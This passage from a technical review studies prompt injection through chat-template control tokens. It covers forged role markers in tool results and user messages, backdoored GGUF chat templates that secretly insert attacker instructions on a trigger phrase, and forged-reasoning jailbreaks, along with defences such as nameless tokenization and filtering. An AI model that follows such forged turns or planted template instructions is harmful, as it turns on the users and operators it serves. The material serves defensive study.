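The option affects only tokens that the tokenizer's configuration declares "special", and 56.2% of the models have at least one control token without that label. The tokens it misses most often mark tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. Developers probably leave the label off because software commonly deletes special tokens when it turns a reply back into text, and an agent framework needs to detect where a tool call begins. As a result, the option can protect the boundaries between turns in the input but leave the boundaries around tool data unprotected.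 This is a particular problem for Qwen3, where only the tool-result tags separate a fetched web page from the user's own request.

The zeros for Meta, Google and OpenAI mean that the option works on their tokenizers when someone turns it on, but these results cover only 16 tokenizers.

Zhan and colleagues got a different figure in a similar census of 400 chat models, 255 (64%) of which have tool or reasoning markers that the option leaves intact. Many of these models share a tokenizer, because a fine-tuned model usually keeps its parent's files. Grouping models whose tokenizers behave identically gave 67 distinct configurations, of which 33 (49%) were exposed in this way, with a median of four unprotected markers each. The share of models is higher than the share of configurations because, on average, nearly eight models use each exposed configuration and about four use each of the others.

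The two counts differ partly because the researchers chose their samples differently. The audit took the top 400 models and kept those that qualified, while Zhan and colleagues went down the download list until 400 had qualified. The counts also cover different tokens. The audit included every control token that a template writes in the sample conversations. Zhan and colleagues counted only tool and reasoning markers, plus a handful of role markers that they counted separately, but they included markers that the template never writes itself. They counted a token only if its id appeared in the prompt when its string was in a message and was absent otherwise. This rule excludes markers that the template adds anyway. An attacker could still insert extra copies of those, so Zhan and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound.

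Neither study measured how much each of these differences matters, but their results agree on individual model families. The census found six unprotected tool and reasoning markers in the Qwen3 models, and the audit found six unprotected control tokens in the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Both found none in Llama 3.1 or GPT-OSS-20B. The census found 13 in DeepSeek-V3.1, the most of any model that Zhan and colleagues list by name.

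### What serving software does with typed markers

A typed marker becomes a control token only if the software between the message and the model lets it through. Zhan and colleagues put six chat and tool markers into user messages and tool results in version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a popular program for serving open models, and all six reached the model as reserved ids. Later versions may behave differently. Some hosted services reject messages that contain a reserved string, for example through a setting in OpenAI's tiktoken library, and the researchers left those services out of their study. Ding's (2025) talk at the Black Hat security conference, *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, describes using typed control tokens to crash the serving software.

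The documentation for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, describes a newer approach. Its template engine can label each piece of text with its origin and keep the labels when it joins the pieces. A short conversation then becomes three labeled pieces: the template's opening, the user's message and the template's closing. The next program can look for markers only in the opening and closing. By contrast, fixing the injection risks of chat templates is a stated non-goal of Minja, an earlier template engine meant for projects such as llama.cpp.

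This labelling doesn't necessarily protect llama.cpp users. A programmer has to switch it on, and the documentation describes what the server program "can" do with the labels without specifying that it does so by default. Debian's manual page for llama.cpp's separate tokenizing tool lists an option to stop it from parsing control tokens, which implies that it normally parses them.

Labelling also causes some problems. If a template builds a marker from message data, for example by putting brackets around the role name stored with each message, the engine labels the role name as user input and the marker doesn't work. Some templates put a space before the message, and the tokenizer now encodes that space separately, which gives the model a slightly unusual split. When a template uses a function that combines strings, the result counts as user input only if every part did, so it seems a marker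 typed by a user could get through if the template combined it with its own text this way.

### Control tokens without names

*Nameless Tokenization* proposes encoding message content with an encoder that cannot produce control tokens. A nameless token keeps its reserved id and input vector, but no string encodes to it.

The researchers copy the model's tokenizer, empty the copy's table of reserved strings, and remove a step that adds sentence markers. The vocabulary and merge rules stay the same. They then run the chat template with a placeholder where each message should go, so any marker in the output must come from the template. They split the output at those markers and insert the reserved ids directly. Finally, they replace the placeholders with the messages and tokenize the text between the markers with the modified copy.

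For the greeting "Hello assistant" in Qwen3's template, the method writes 151644 for the start of the turn, encodes the role name, the line break and the greeting together as 872, 198, 9707 and 17847, then writes 151645 for the end of the turn and 198 for a last line break. The standard tokenizer gives the same seven numbers. But if the user types the turn marker after the greeting, the modified copy has no entry for it and splits it into six ordinary tokens. Encoding each stretch in one go matters because merges can cross the border between the template's text and the message, so encoding them separately could change the split there.

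The researchers state the guarantee as

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

where E(t) is the set of ids that the content encoder produces from t, and C is the set of reserved ids that the template uses. The property comes from the way the encoder is built, so nobody has to list dangerous strings or predict odd spellings. They tested it anyway on 16,415 altered markers, with changed capitals, inserted spaces, invisible characters and different Unicode forms. Standard tokenization produced a reserved id for 27.3% of these, the splitting option for 5.1% and nameless tokenization for none.

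The guarantee holds only if the emptied table is the only way to reach a reserved id, which isn't true of every model. In Kimi-K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Zhan and colleagues found five tool markers in the ordinary vocabulary, where the tokenizer can produce them without the table. They had developed a very similar encoder, and for Kimi-K2 they added a search for the shortest sequence of tokens that encodes the text without the forbidden ids. Such a sequence always exists because the vocabulary includes a token for every possible byte.

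Zhan and colleagues also warn about calling the merging step directly to skip the table. This bypasses the text preparation that comes before merging, so leading spaces and some accents disappear, and an emoji produces no tokens. A quick test on the control markers wouldn't reveal the damage because they contain only plain keyboard characters.

Neither encoder seems to harm performance on normal text. Nameless tokenization produced the standard ids for every attack-free prompt in its study, and average accuracy was 88.9%, versus 89.1% without it. The difference came from one model whose output varies between runs. Zhan and colleagues' encoder changed no tokens in 562 harmless tool outputs from two agent benchmarks. On 57 ordinary agent tasks, the success rate was 69.0% with the encoder and 64.9% without it, but a test of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage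 points or more.

These methods block only one route. A caller who can submit token ids directly can still send a reserved one, and so can an application that assembles its prompts outside the protected code. Plain-language instructions pass through unchanged. The text of a forged marker remains in the message, and the model may still treat it as a boundary. For one type of forged turn, the models became more likely to comply on average.

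### Deleting or disguising markers

A simpler defence is to search messages for marker strings before tokenization and remove the strings, mask them with a placeholder, or escape them by swapping in lookalike characters. In the test on 16,415 altered markers, these filters blocked every reserved id, as nameless tokenization did, but they change what the user wrote.

*Nameless Tokenization* measures that drawback with 200 test items whose answers depend on the markers. Each item contains a block of text that resembles a server log with part of an old prompt in it. The model has to copy the block exactly, name the first marker, count the markers or rewrite the block with each marker replaced by "REDACTED". The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over five models.

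| Treatment of the message | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Strip | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Mask | 0.0% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Escape | 0.0% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

Models did badly without treatment because copying a marker means producing its reserved id, which can end the reply immediately. Masking and escaping preserve the number and position of the markers but lose their text. Nameless tokenization led overall because it did better on the first two tasks, which need the exact text. On redaction, it scored slightly lower than masking and escaping.

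The items are artificial, so the scores don't measure how often filtering would cause problems in real use. Such problems may be rare. Since the encoder by Zhan and colleagues changed nothing in those 562 tool outputs, none of them can have contained a reserved string. Developers who ask a model about their own prompt logs or about documentation for chat templates are the most likely to notice the filtering. Someone who controls the tokenizer has little reason to accept even that drawback. But customers of a hosted service usually can't change the tokenizer, so filtering messages before sending them may be the only one of these defences available to them.

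### Templates that someone has altered

All of these defences depend on the template being trustworthy. Nameless tokenization in particular turns every marker that the template adds into a real control token. But most chat templates are small programs written in Jinja2, and anyone who redistributes a model file can edit them.

Many people who run open models download them as GGUF files, each of which contains the weights, the tokenizer settings and the chat template. The original developers often release only full-size weights, and volunteers produce the compressed versions that fit on ordinary computers. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026).

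Fogel and colleagues tested what a dishonest volunteer could do by adding fewer than ten lines to the template and leaving the weights unchanged. The lines check whether the latest message contains a certain ordinary phrase. If it does, the template inserts a hidden instruction before the operator's system message. Otherwise, it produces the same prompt as the original template. The attacker doesn't need to be there to trigger it, because the victim eventually uses the phrase by chance.

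The researchers tested 18 models from seven families with the original and the altered template, each with and without the phrase. They used 500 factual questions per combination. When the phrase was present, the altered template gave the model a hidden instruction to produce plausible wrong answers, and average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. The phrase alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points.

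In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. Models complied 90% of the time when the address was to appear openly, 81% when it was to go in a part of the reply that readers don't normally see, and 67% when it had to be encoded. They never included the address in the other three conditions. Results for three of the models differed by less than 5% on average across four serving programs, as expected, since all four run whatever template the file contains.

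Larger models were usually easier to misuse. Under the hidden instruction, the smallest Llama model still answered 19.2% of the questions correctly, while the 70-billion-parameter model answered 0.2% correctly. Fogel and colleagues link this to better instruction-following but say they haven't established it as the cause. In these experiments, the models receive an instruction where the operator's instructions belong and follow it, which isn't a malfunction.

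Agents followed the hidden instructions too, though less consistently. On AgentDojo, attackers achieved their goal in 68.9% of cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with a Mistral model and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the phrase, they succeeded in no more than 0.8%. Qwen3-8B's low rate doesn't seem to reflect resistance, because in most of the failed attacks its reasoning either dealt only with the user's task or ran out of space. A defence that marks tool results as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the instruction wasn't in a tool result. On a second benchmark, a defensive prompt cut the Mistral model's rate from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

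Running the model on ordinary conversations is a poor way to detect such a template, because the template does nothing unusual until the phrase appears. Malware scanners don't catch it either. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, which they removed after the test, and show one that passed all the site's security scans without a warning. Those scans look for malicious code and unsafe file formats, and the altered template contains neither. After a flaw found in 2024 let templates run arbitrary code on the user's computer, developers restricted what templates may do. Those restrictions don't block the added lines, which use only the conditions and text operations that any template needs.

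Reading the template, which is plain text, does reveal added lines. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and compares it line by line with another copy, such as the one the original developer published. The comparison also shows legitimate changes, and organisations often edit templates to add their own system messages or safety rules. The researchers found that adding safety rules to templates, together with a safety-oriented system message, raised refusals of jailbreak prompts by 12.5% on average without causing any refusals in a small set of harmless questions. A platform that flagged every edited template would also flag these safety edits.

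A scanner could instead look for the two steps such a template relies on, checking the user's message for a specific phrase and then adding text to the system message. The researchers say this would have caught their own files, but an attacker who expected the check could disguise the added lines. Reviewing templates by hand may also be practical, because the 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates. A platform could review each one once and recognise the copies.

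Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to two companies in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that the problem was not a vulnerability in its system and that it planned no immediate change. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, answered that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

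## Does a forged role marker work through its token or its text?

A forged role marker can work through both its token and its text, and which matters more depends on the model and on where the marker appears. In one study, researchers planted a forged turn in a tool result. Encoding its markers as ordinary text removed most of the attack's effect on three of four model families, but little of it on Qwen3-8B. In a second study, which put the forged turn in a user's message, four of five models followed it almost as often without control tokens as with them. Adding a warning to the system message made control tokens matter far more for two of those five.

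### Imitating the template

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, measured how much imitating the chat template helps an attacker. Their ordinary injection was plain text in a tool result, with a sentence telling the model to ignore everything earlier, followed by an instruction. The ChatInject version used the same words but formatted them as a forged conversation, with the first sentence in a system turn and the instruction in a user turn. Averaged over six open models, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 5.18% for the ordinary injection and 32.05% for the ChatInject version. On InjecAgent, the two rates were 15.13% and 45.90%.

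The gain varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 followed none of the plain injections but 57.3% of those written in its own template. For xAI's Grok-2, the rate rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues attribute this small gain to Grok-2's template, which marks roles with little more than a separator.

These results don't show whether a marker works through its text or its id, because a plain injection has neither. One of the follow-up tests has the same problem. Rewriting the template in look-alike Unicode characters reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 54.8% to 17.5% for Qwen3 and from 51.4% to 0.3% for GPT-OSS, the same rates as for the plain injection. The rewriting removes the reserved ids, but it also changes the text, because a tokenizer treats a look-alike letter as a different letter.

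Another test seems to support the text explanation. The researchers altered 10% of the template's characters at random, and the attack still outperformed the plain version on all three models tested. But edits at that rate would leave a twelve-character marker intact about 28% of the time (0.9¹²), so some reserved ids may have survived.

Results on closed models are just as ambiguous. Qwen3's template raised the attack success rate on OpenAI's GPT-4o from 9.6% to 31.7%. Qwen3 uses OpenAI's ChatML layout, so GPT-4o may have learned the markers in training, but outsiders can't tell whether the markers were encoded as reserved token ids or as ordinary text. The same uncertainty applies to the open models, because they also ran on hosted services.

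### The same text with different ids

Zhan and colleagues separated the effect of a marker's token from that of its text by sending token ids directly to the models. In each of their InjecAgent cases, the tool response contained a forged block that closed the tool turn, opened a system turn with the attacker's instruction, and opened a new user turn.

Each case has three encodings of the same text. In the Reserved condition, the forged markers keep their reserved ids, as they do under default tokenizer settings. In the Split condition, the markers become ordinary tokens. In the Matched condition, the markers keep their reserved ids, but ordinary words near the start of the tool response are cut into unusual pieces until the prompt has as many tokens as in Split.

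Matched is needed because splitting a marker has two effects. It removes the reserved id, and it makes the prompt longer, by 15 to 17 tokens on Qwen3 and 31 to 33 on Llama 3.1. Unusual splits can change a model's behaviour by themselves, so a drop from Reserved to Split might come from the extra tokens. Matched and Split have the same text and the same length, and they differ in whether the markers have their reserved ids. Zhan and colleagues call the difference between them the identity gap:

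identity gap = success rate in Matched − success rate in Split

On the direct-harm cases, the gap is about 58 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B (97.8 − 39.7) and about 8 for Qwen3-8B (83.4 − 75.3).

The table gives the results for 400 cases of each attack type. Direct-harm attacks try to make the model call a harmful tool, and data-stealing attacks try to make it send the user's data to the attacker. The plain version labels the roles with words, such as "System:", instead of markers.

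| Model | Attack | Plain | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
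| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

Matched stays within 1.7 points of Reserved throughout, so the extra tokens alone barely reduce the attack's success. On Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, the reserved ids account for most of the attack's effect. Without them, the forged template is less effective than plain words on Llama and Seed-OSS.

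Matched adds its extra tokens some distance before the first marker, whereas Split breaks up the marker itself, so Zhan and colleagues also tried splitting the words right next to the markers. Llama's direct-harm gap fell to 44 points when they split the words just after a marker, but it stayed close to 58 when they split the words just before one. The gaps for GLM and Seed-OSS hardly changed in either case.

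Qwen3-8B's small gap is less settled. It ranged from 4.9 to 8.1 points across three samples of direct-harm cases, and only one sample gave a statistically significant gap in every run. On all 510 direct-harm cases, the gap was 7.1 points and significant in every run. The gap also depends on the forged text. With two other forged blocks, it was −0.3 and 18.8 points on Qwen3-8B, but 54.6 and 61.5 on Llama. With the original block, the larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18.0 points.

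The reserved ids also matter in complete agent tasks, though the gaps are smaller, partly because the attack succeeds less often there. On 409 pairs of user tasks and planted tasks from AgentDojo, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack's success rate on Llama fell from 22.5% in Reserved to 6.7% in Split, a 70% relative drop.

The tokenizer's splitting option covers all the markers in these forged blocks. Zhan and colleagues also built a block from tool markers that the option doesn't cover. This block closes the real tool result and opens a fake one. Its identity gap was between 9.4 and 19.9 points on the four models they tested. With the reserved ids in place, the fake tool result was a weaker attack than the forged system turn by 18 to 51 points, but unlike the system turn, it keeps its reserved ids when the option is on.

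### What the characters contribute

On Qwen3-8B, the forged template kept most of its effect in the Split condition, where it scored 55 points higher than plain words on direct harm. Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each split marker to test whether the model was responding to its own marker or to anything that looked like one. This change keeps the marker's length, general look and number of tokens.

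Success on Qwen3-8B fell by 39 points, so the model must recognise the exact spelling of its marker, even in ordinary tokens. The same change lowered success by 10 points on Qwen3-32B and changed it by less than 5 points on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS. Qwen3-8B might have learned the spelling from text about chat templates, but the experiment doesn't show how the model learned it.

### The vector at the marker's position

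A reserved id affects the model only through the input vector it selects. Zhan and colleagues isolated the vector's effect by keeping the token sequence from the Reserved condition and replacing the vector at each marker. The table shows attack success on the 510 direct-harm cases.

| Vector at the marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Another control token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |
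| The nearest ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| The average for the marker's ordinary pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| None replaced, marker split into ordinary tokens | 39.8% | 78.2% |

On Llama, the attack worked almost as well with the vector of a different control token, which normally marks a call to a built-in tool. This suggests that the model reacts to a general sign of structure and doesn't need the exact marker for a new turn. The vector of a nearby ordinary token worked too, so a token doesn't have to be reserved to have this effect, as long as the model treats its vector in a similar way.

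Averaging the vectors of the marker's pieces recovered only part of the effect. In a related test, the researchers looked for the split of each marker whose average vector came closest to the reserved one. Restoring the reserved id still added 18 to 47 points on three models.

Qwen3-8B's results are harder to interpret because only about 6 points separate Reserved from Split in this experiment. The two ordinary replacements seem to remove the advantage of the reserved id, but differences this small support few finer conclusions.

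### Chat training and reasoning

Zhan and colleagues suggest that a marker's vector gets its influence from chat training, where the marker appears only at real turn boundaries. If so, a chat model should favour the reserved id more than its base model does. Base models don't stop at the end of a turn, so the researchers couldn't count their tool calls in the usual way. Instead, they supplied the start of a tool call and compared the logit for the first token of the attacker's tool with the logit for the first token of the user's tool.

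Chat training moved the identity gap towards the reserved marker in all three pairs of models. The gap in logits rose from 0.15 to 7.82 for Qwen3-1.7B, from −0.46 to 0.68 for Qwen3-8B and from −2.60 to 0.33 for Seed-OSS-36B. A gap of 0.68 means the reserved ids roughly double the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's, since e^0.68 is about 2. None of the base models had a gap clearly in favour of the reserved marker.

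The direction of the change supports the explanation, but the sizes of the logit gaps don't match the models' behaviour. Seed-OSS-36B has the smallest gap of the three chat models, yet its reserved ids raised attack success by nearly 59 points. This may be because the researchers began every tool call in Qwen3's format, which differs from Seed-OSS's.

Reasoning explains much of Qwen3-8B's unusual result. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it acts, but a setting in the chat template can turn this off. With reasoning off, attack success on direct harm fell from 75.3% to 35.8% in Split and rose slightly in Matched, so the identity gap grew from 8 to 50 points. On data stealing, the gap grew from almost nothing to 26 points.

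Qwen3-8B can probably recognize a new turn from the marker's characters, but usually only by reasoning. With the reserved ids, it follows the forged turn without reasoning. When the markers were split, 64% of its replies to direct-harm cases contained no tool call with reasoning off, compared with 25% with reasoning on. Reasoning helps the attacker here, although it protected GPT-OSS-120B against prefills.

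Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B resembles Llama-3.1-8B, which has no reasoning mode and against which 39.7% of the split attacks succeeded. But reasoning can't account for all the differences between model families. GLM-4.5 also reasons before it acts, yet the split attack on direct harm succeeded only 11.1% of the time.

### Why an earlier test found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues had earlier compared reserved and split markers on Qwen3-8B in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) and reached the opposite conclusion. They selected cases in which their forged template worked and a plain injection failed. Splitting the role markers into single characters lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%, but removing the markers' brackets instead lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like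 a tag, not on particular special tokens.

Zhan and colleagues found that the same character-by-character split lowers the attack's success rate on Qwen3-8B by 54 points, compared with a control of equal length. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Deng and colleagues reported a probability that was already at its maximum. When Zhan and colleagues calculated a similar probability on their own cases, selected in the same way, it fell only from 99.998% to 99.860% for Qwen3-8B, but from 95.5% to 55.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

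The probability can be this close to 1 even though many attacks failed, because the second team supplied the start of a tool call and measured only which tool the model would name. In a normal run, the model may never start a call. With markers split in the usual way, about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's replies contained no tool call, and about a quarter of the attacks failed. Missing calls, which this probability doesn't capture, could therefore account for nearly all the failures.

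The selection of cases doesn't explain the earlier result, because applying that selection to Zhan and colleagues' data raised Qwen3-8B's direct-harm gap from 8.1 to 12.8 points. Even in the original experiment, the model reacted to the change in token ids, since the attention weight on the planted text fell from 10.82 to 6.22 on the researchers' scale after the split.

Deng and colleagues were partly right about Qwen3-8B, where the marker's text accounts for most of the attack's effect when the model can reason. Their conclusion doesn't extend to Llama. Their forged template came from an automated search, while Zhan and colleagues used simpler ones, so nobody has measured the identity gap for Deng and colleagues' exact template.

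### Forged turns in a user's message

*Nameless Tokenization*, which proposes an encoder that keeps control tokens out of messages, also compares reserved and ordinary markers. The researchers gave five models 296 simple tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or answering a question about a passage. They modified the text in the user's message to include an instruction to print a harmless code, and counted an attack as successful if the code appeared in the reply.

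In the main version, the planted text closed the user's turn, added a short assistant reply and opened a new user turn with the instruction. The forged turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with reserved ids and 92.8% with the same markers as ordinary text. The instruction alone, with no marker, succeeded 62.4% of the time. On average, the text of the markers added 30.4 percentage points and the reserved ids added another 7.1. Misspelled markers in ordinary tokens worked as well as correctly spelled ones, succeeding 93.0% of the time.

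The researchers repeated the test with an added sentence in the system message that told the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instruction inside it. The table compares the test with and without that sentence.

| Model | System message | No marker | Markers as text | Markers with reserved ids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Task only | 57.8% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | With warning | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
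| Llama-3.1-8B | Task only | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With warning | 3.7% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Task only | 3.0% | 67.2% | 100.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | With warning | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Task only | 89.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | With warning | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Task only | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | With warning | 99.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

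Without the warning, this test has a ceiling problem too. On four of the five models, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time with markers as text, so reserved ids could add at most 2 points. Only Ministral-3-8B, a small model from Mistral, had much room for a larger increase, and its 32.8-point rise accounts for almost all of the 7.1-point average. The average is therefore weak evidence of how much these models rely on reserved ids in harder conditions.

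The warning stopped nearly all plain injections on Llama and Ministral, but forged turns with reserved ids still succeeded at least 98% of the time. Removing the ids cut their success rate by 48 percentage points on Llama and 76 on Ministral. The ids made little difference on the other models. Gemma resisted most attacks after the warning, GPT-OSS resisted none, and Qwen3.8-27B followed the plain injection more often than either kind of forged turn.

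The success of a forged tool result depended more on reserved ids. Removing the ids lowered the average success rate from 33.1% to 7.4% across the two models whose templates have a tool role. Nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, whose rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%. With the warning, its rate fell from 53.4% to 0.7%. The attack didn't work on Ministral even with the ids.

With a forged system turn, removing the ids made the attack more successful. Under the task-only system message, the average success rate rose from 46.9% to 68.0%. The rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama, from 8.8% to 51.7% on Gemma and from 0.0% to 27.0% on Ministral. It fell from 100.0% to 71.3% on Qwen3.8-27B and barely changed on GPT-OSS.

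The instruction's placement may explain this. In the Llama version, the reserved markers put the instruction in a separate system turn, followed by an empty user turn. Without the reserved token ids, the instruction stayed in the message the model was answering, where Llama already follows many instructions.

### Why the results differ

Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies, which makes it possible to compare the effect of reserved ids within one model.

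| Place of the planted text | Forged turn | System message warns? | With reserved ids | As ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result (direct harm) | System | No | 98.2% | 39.7% |
| User's message | User | No | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| User's message | User | Yes | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| User's message | System | No | 25.7% | 90.9% |

The channel probably explains much of the difference. Tool results rank lowest in the instruction hierarchy, so an instruction there can gain a lot from a convincing new turn. A user's message already has authority, and the markers' text was enough to bring Llama's obedience close to 100%. The warning reduces that authority, and the gain from using the reserved ids then rises from almost nothing to 48 points. Those two rows differ by only one sentence, so comparing them gives better evidence than comparing separate studies.

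The role named in the forged turn matters less, at least in a tool result. When Zhan and colleagues changed the forged system turn to a user turn, the direct-harm gap was still 55 points on Llama and 8 on Qwen3-8B. On GLM-4.5 it fell from 59 points to 34, because that model obeyed a split user turn more often than a split system turn.

The tasks differ too. In InjecAgent, the model has to call a harmful tool, while in the other study it only has to print a meaningless code. A model might print the code even when the instruction has little authority, but call the tool only when a user or developer clearly tells it to. Neither study put the same instruction in both channels, so the effects of channel and task can't be fully separated.

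Models still differ when these conditions are the same. In a tool result, removing the reserved ids weakens the attack far more on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS than on Qwen3-8B with reasoning. In a user's message with a warning, it weakens the attack far more on Llama and Ministral than on the other three models. The model families differ in size, training data and template, and no experiment has isolated which of these causes the differences.

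An agent's operator can block the simplest form of the attack on several model families by keeping reserved token ids out of tool results. But when Zhan and colleagues let the attacker adapt to this defence, the attacker regained most of the lost success. The remaining difference was 1.6 to 12.2 points on direct harm across four models, and zero on data stealing, which was tested on one model.

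## Why do models mistake who is speaking?

A model could identify who wrote a passage by looking back to the last genuine control token and reading the role name beside it. Forged markers encoded as ordinary text should have no effect on a model that follows this rule, yet they fool many models. This is probably because writing style, position and marker-like text also indicate the speaker in almost every normal conversation. A model can learn to rely on those cues during training and make hardly any mistakes until an attacker imitates them.

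### Role probes

Ye and colleagues measured which role a model assigns to each token, using classifiers they call role probes that take the model's internal vector for the token as input. To train the probes, they put each of 250 passages of web text inside the markers of every role in turn. The copies of a passage contain the same words, so a probe can tell them apart only by how the markers change the vectors. In ordinary conversations, text inside user markers also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them might learn to recognize only that style.

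For each role r, the probe computes a number s_r, a weighted sum of the entries in the vector, and converts these numbers into probabilities:

P(r) = e^(s_r) / (sum of e^s over all roles)

If the numbers were 3 for reasoning, 1 for user and 0 for assistant, the probability of reasoning would be 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7 + 1), or 84%.

Ye and colleagues then tried the probes on a short conversation in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. The conversation contains the user's questions, the model's reasoning and its answers. The researchers ran it through the model with the correct markers, with no markers, and with everything inside a single user turn. For each kind of text, the table shows the average probability that the probes gave to its original role.

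| Markers | Reasoning text | User's text | Assistant's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| One user turn around everything | 85% | 82% | 92% |

In the last row, the reasoning text had an average user probability of only 2%, although user markers enclosed it. The probe had learned only the effect of markers, but it still identified reasoning by its style. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "marked as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way, and that style outweighs the markers when the two conflict.

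A repeat of the test on four open models placed 200 real conversations entirely inside tool markers. An agent faces much the same situation when a web page contains text that sounds like a user. The user's text kept a user probability of 76% to 88%, and its tool probability never exceeded 20%. The wrong markers lowered the user probability by 3 to 12 percentage points compared with the correct ones.

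### Forged reasoning

To test whether attackers can exploit a model's reliance on its own reasoning, Ye and colleagues added a passage to each harmful request that imitates the model's reasoning style and concludes that the request is allowed. Six OpenAI models from 2025 complied with at most 4% of the StrongREJECT requests without the forged reasoning and about 60% on average with it. Rates with the forged reasoning ranged from 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 models and exceeded 80% for the others. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models didn't evaluate the argument.

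Another model rewrote each forged passage in ordinary prose to separate the argument from its style, and the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the average reasoning probability was 79% for the forged passages, 68% for the model's real reasoning, and 29% for the rewritten passages.

Tokenization contributes to this too. In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning starts directly after a marker, so its first word has no space in front and gets a different token id from the same word mid-sentence. For one common opening word, only the version without the space strongly raised the reasoning probability.

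The attack worked more often when a passage registered more strongly as reasoning. When the researchers sorted 626 attempts by reasoning probability, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. Part of this trend comes from pooling the original passages with the rewrites, which differ in many ways besides the role the model assigns them.

In an experiment with agents, Ye and colleagues avoided some of that problem by keeping the planted command the same and varying only the text around it. They wrote 212 framings. Some identify the speaker in plain words, some imitate the markers of other model families, and some give no hint of who is speaking. They hid the framed command in web pages that gpt-oss-20b had to summarise, and measured the user probability of the command's own tokens. Over 1,000 attempts, the command's success rate rose from 2% in the group with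 the lowest user probability to 70% in the group with the highest.

The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for the role each framing declared. Their estimate implies that a 10-point rise in user probability goes with about 1.8 times the odds of success (e^0.601). The probe therefore picks up more than whether a framing says "user". But the researchers changed the text rather than the model's internal state, so a framing could raise both the user probability and the success rate without the first causing the second.

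In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI found a similar association in newer models. They adapted the probes to measure how much planted text resembles a system message, then compared 2,000 attacks on each model with 1,000 harmless inputs.

| Attacks compared with harmless inputs | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AUC | 0.82 | 0.80 |
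| Failed attacks, AUC | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Successful attacks looked more like system text than failed ones, although the difference on Gemma was small. How far the model's attention moved away from the trusted instruction better distinguished successful attacks from failed ones, with an AUC of 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma. Role confusion may therefore be only part of what makes an injection work, or the adapted probe may measure it poorly.

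### Content and structure

Edelman and colleagues agree that models infer roles from style, but they argue that false structure also misleads models. They distinguish content cues, which are a message's style and meaning, from structure cues, which are the tokens around the message. Structure cues include both genuine control tokens and ordinary text that looks like a marker.

Their "Who Said What" test measures the two kinds of cue separately. The researchers give a model a conversation, choose a few words that occur in it exactly once, and ask whether the message containing them was a tool result. They count whichever of "Yes" or "No" has the higher logit as the model's answer.

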